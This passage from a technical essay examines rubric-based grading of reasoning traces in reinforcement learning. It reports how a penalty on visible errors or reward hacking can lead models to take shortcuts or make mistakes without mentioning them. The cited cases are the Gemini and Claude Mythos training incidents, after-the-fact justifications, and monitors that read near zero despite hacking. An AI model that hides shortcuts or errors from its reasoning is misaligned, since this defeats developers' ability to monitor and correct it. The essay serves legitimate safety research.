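| Miscalibrated weighting | Gives minor points too much influence | "Doesn't underline the answer" fails the trace |

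Redundant items do less harm under the any-item rule than in an ordinary rubric, but rigid items do more. In an ordinary rubric, a rigid item takes a few points off a response, but under this rule it fails every trace that uses another valid method.

The any-item rule does avoid one weakness of weighted sums, which can give a high score to a response that fails an essential criterion. Aich and colleagues calculated how much of its score a response could keep if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others. Across 60 expert-written rubrics, the worst case averaged 95%.

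They also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria than to more essential ones. The "expert panel" behind this finding was GPT-5.5 playing five specialists for each task. The result is a good reason to check the weights, but it doesn't show that the human experts were wrong.

To test whether faults can be diagnosed automatically, Aich and colleagues damaged good rubrics in 720 ways. They calculated 17 measures of each rubric, such as how relevant its criteria were, and trained a simple classifier on the changes. In 75.0% of cases, it correctly identified which of eight kinds of damage a rubric had. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics directly, was right in 56.7% of cases and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

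The comparison favors the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, while Claude saw only one version. A developer with a new error rubric has no perfect original to compare it with. Claude also tended to find faults in good rubrics, so it is risky to let a model repair a rubric without testing the result.

People can apply the categories fairly consistently. Pairs of annotators using an earlier version of the taxonomy, *RIFT* (2026), agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to medical benchmarks, adds a fault called "low signal", where a rubric gives nearly equal scores to responses of very different quality. A stale error rubric that passes almost everything has this fault. A developer would find it by scoring the policy's current responses, since the rubric's wording would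 not reveal it.

Aich and colleagues haven't yet compared policies trained on sound rubrics with policies trained on damaged ones. Until someone does, it is hard to say which faults are most urgent to repair.

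## Whether graded reasoning can still be trusted

A policy can avoid a penalty for visible mistakes by not making mistakes or by not writing them down. It can leave them out because much of a language model's computation never appears in the text it writes. A model can settle on an answer first and then write a derivation that leads to it.

An error rubric rewards both changes equally. Let $e$ be the share of traces in which the policy makes a listed error, and $w$ the chance that it writes the error where the judge can see it. The share of traces that pass a judge who never misreads the text is

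$$1 - e\,w$$

If the policy's error rate $e$ is 60% and the chance $w$ that it writes its errors down is 90%, the judge passes 46% of traces. Halving either $e$ or $w$ raises that to 73%. GRPO uses only the rewards, so it reinforces whichever change appears first.

The difference matters for more than accuracy, because developers also read reasoning traces (often called chains of thought) to find out what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching actions and outputs alone. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that traces can also contain things the answer leaves out, which helps developers spot deception. Traces are already an incomplete record, as that title suggests, and rewarding clean-looking reasoning could make them a worse one while every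 score improves.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google measured this effect in a training run where a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. They give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

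The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a LessWrong thread, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

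To see how these figures fit together, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end:

| Shortcuts | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned shortcuts quadruple, while mentioned ones fall by only a tenth. These estimates are rough because the 26% refers to features associated with hacking, not to a count of hacks. Still, a developer who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably become more common. Reading every trace for an admission would have worked better, but it would have caught only 64% of the shortcuts at the end, down from 89% at the start.

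In a comparable run where the grader wasn't shown the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. So the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although there was only one run of each kind. The penalty may not have caused the extra shortcuts, which can spread during reinforcement learning without it. OpenAI had already found that when developers strongly supervise the reasoning directly, models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

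Anthropic has had the same kind of accident as Google. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer who grades traces with an error rubric deliberately exposes all of them to the reward function.

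### How an error differs from a shortcut

Google's model could earn more reward by taking a shortcut but would lose reward by disclosing it, so its best strategy was to take the shortcut without mentioning it. An ordinary reasoning error brings no such gain. For example, a policy that multiplies 6 by 10 to count the numbers divisible by both will probably get the wrong answer.

An error is harder to hide than a shortcut. A model can take a shortcut without writing it down, but in a long calculation it needs its written intermediate results to continue, including the faulty ones. If part of the reward comes from an answer key, hiding the error doesn't increase that part.

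Error rubrics are meant for tasks with no answer key, and there the resemblance is much closer, because the reward doesn't penalize a wrong answer in itself. A policy that can't solve a problem gets 0 if it shows its faulty step, and 1 if it leaves the step out and the judge accepts the rest.

Miracle steps, the unexplained jumps to a right answer, resemble shortcuts even when there is an answer key. Mang and colleagues think that memorised answers lie behind some of these jumps. They doubt that lucky guessing explains them, partly because, without reasoning, the small model could produce right answers about as often on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions, as on the AIME, where they are whole numbers below 1,000. If they are right, a penalty for miracle steps doesn't remove the memorised answers, and the policy only has to write something more convincing before giving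 them.

An error rubric can even directly penalise a policy for showing a mistake that it then corrects. Suppose a trace multiplies 6 by 10, notices that the two numbers share a factor and switches to 30. A judge may match the first step to a rubric item and fail the trace. In the detection tests of Weir and colleagues, the judge read compressed traces, which leave out abandoned attempts, but in the training runs it read the full traces. Training this way can reward a policy for not writing down its mistakes, including those it would have corrected. This could also lower accuracy, since Weir and colleagues point out that many models need such exploration to reach the right answer.

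### Sounder reasoning or better presentation

Leaving the reasoning ungraded can also make it less informative. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that when only the final answer is graded, it can come to depend less on the written reasoning.

Grading the steps seems to help, since miracle steps fell by 71% after training with the Rubric Reward Model. But Gemini counted the miracle steps, and its count could have fallen just as much if the policy had only learned to disguise them.

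One of Mang and colleagues' examples shows how that could happen. The problem is to find all pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation. The policy tries two pairs, and both lead to contradictions. It then tries $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$ without explaining where they came from. It checks this pair for $n = 1$, makes a weak attempt to rule out others, and gives the pair as its answer, which is correct.

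This is bad mathematics, but it is a fairly honest record of a guess. Under a rubric that penalises unexplained jumps, the policy could raise its score by deriving the pair, or by introducing the same guess with a sentence about how fast the two sides of the equation grow, so that the pair seems to follow. A strict judge would penalise the missing argument. If the policy then supplied a valid one, the judge still couldn't tell whether it had found the pair that way or had worked backwards from the answer.

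The judge's verdict depends only on the text, so two policies that write the same text get the same reward, even if they reached it differently. A stronger judge rejects more bad arguments, but it can't tell whether a good argument was written after the model had settled on its answer. This is a problem for people who read the trace to learn how the model works, though not for those who only want a proof, since a valid proof is valid however the policy found it. Mang and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes invent plausible justifications for answers they already favour, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency.

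*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) shows that a good score can reveal little. In runs that differed only in random seed, a monitor of reward hacking gave the same low reading whether the run contained little hacking or almost nothing else. Concealment isn't inevitable, though. Earlier work discussed in the paper, on monitors that read a model's internal activations, found both honest and concealed outcomes, depending on the strength of the detector, how hard training pushed against it, and the regularisation, which limits how far the policy can move from its starting point.

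Evidence from outside the graded text can show that some of the improvement is real. Step-wise rubric rewards raised accuracy against an answer key, and better presentation alone wouldn't make more answers match the key. On a task with no key, the developer loses this check too.

A developer can also test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. For example, a sound trace might count the numbers up to 600 that are divisible by both 6 and 10. The developer changes the least common multiple in the trace from 30 to 40 and lets the policy continue from there. If the policy uses the written step, it should answer 15. If it still answers 20, it either detected the change or got its answer some other way.

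Another method, TRACE, measures how much of a trace the policy has to write before it has enough to earn its reward. If the first tenth is enough, the rest may not contribute to the answer. Both tests are better kept for audits, because a policy trained against them could learn to pass them too.

### Grading the solution instead

Many reasoning models write private reasoning, which serves as working notes, before writing a response for the reader. A developer could let the judge read only the response and leave the reasoning ungraded.

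The main methods differ in whether the judge grades the model's private reasoning, and the boundary between that reasoning and the written solution isn't always clear. Weir and colleagues define a trace as everything the model writes up to and including its final answer. They trained a Qwen model in its thinking mode, so their judge graded the private reasoning. However, fine-tuning on worked solutions had made these traces short, so they may have looked more like written solutions than a reasoning model's usual thinking. Mang and colleagues also grade the whole trace. In their example, the policy works out the problem and presents its solution in the same text.

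Xie and colleagues grade numbered steps. The policy often corrects itself in these steps, which suggests that it did much of its thinking there too, although the format sounds more like a solution written for a reader. Shao and colleagues come closest to grading only a finished product, since their judge scores the proof and the policy's assessment of it.

Rewarding presentation does much less harm if the judge grades only the solution, because readers want a clear and complete argument there. The judge also wouldn't need to compress the solution, since it shouldn't contain abandoned attempts. Developers can still compare the solution with the private notes and see if the policy wrote that it remembered an answer but then presented a careful derivation. Google's comparison run gives some support for this, because the model kept mentioning its shortcuts when the grader couldn't see its reasoning.

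*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which training on the output alone can still change a model's private reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe output more likely, because each word depends on those before it, and the reward then reinforces both. With an error rubric, a model might similarly learn to leave doubts and mistakes out of its reasoning because reasoning without them tends to lead to cleaner solutions. The paper proposes two mitigations and reports a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on another.

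A simple way to block the second route would be to apply the rubric's reward only to the words of the solution. Ordinary GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same advantage, including the private notes. But the policy does most of its reasoning in those notes, and on a task without an answer key, no other reward would train them. The policy might then learn to write better solutions without getting better at solving problems.

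A judge that reads only the solution can't see errors that appear only in the policy's private notes. A bare answer would pass a rubric that only lists errors, so the rubric would also need criteria that require the derivation. The developer would have to collect the errors from written solutions, because mistakes found in the notes might seldom appear in the solutions.

Grading only the solution still seems the better choice for any model whose reasoning developers want to monitor. It puts less direct pressure on the notes, and it may miss few additional errors if the solution has to include every important step. Weir and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches, so we don't know how much accuracy would be lost.

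A developer can go further and pay the policy for admitting its mistakes, as Shao and colleagues do with proofs. Suppose the policy knows that its proof has a fatal flaw, and the judge misses such flaws with probability $m$. In the simplest case, a self-assessment earns its full 24% of the reward if it agrees with the judge and nothing if it doesn't. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{deny the flaw: } m, \qquad \text{admit it: } 0.76\,m + 0.24\,(1-m)$$

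Admitting the flaw earns more reward whenever $m$ is below one half, that is, when the judge catches such flaws more often than it misses them. This works only for flaws the policy has noticed. It rewards candour in the text the judge reads, and that candour may or may not carry over to the private notes.
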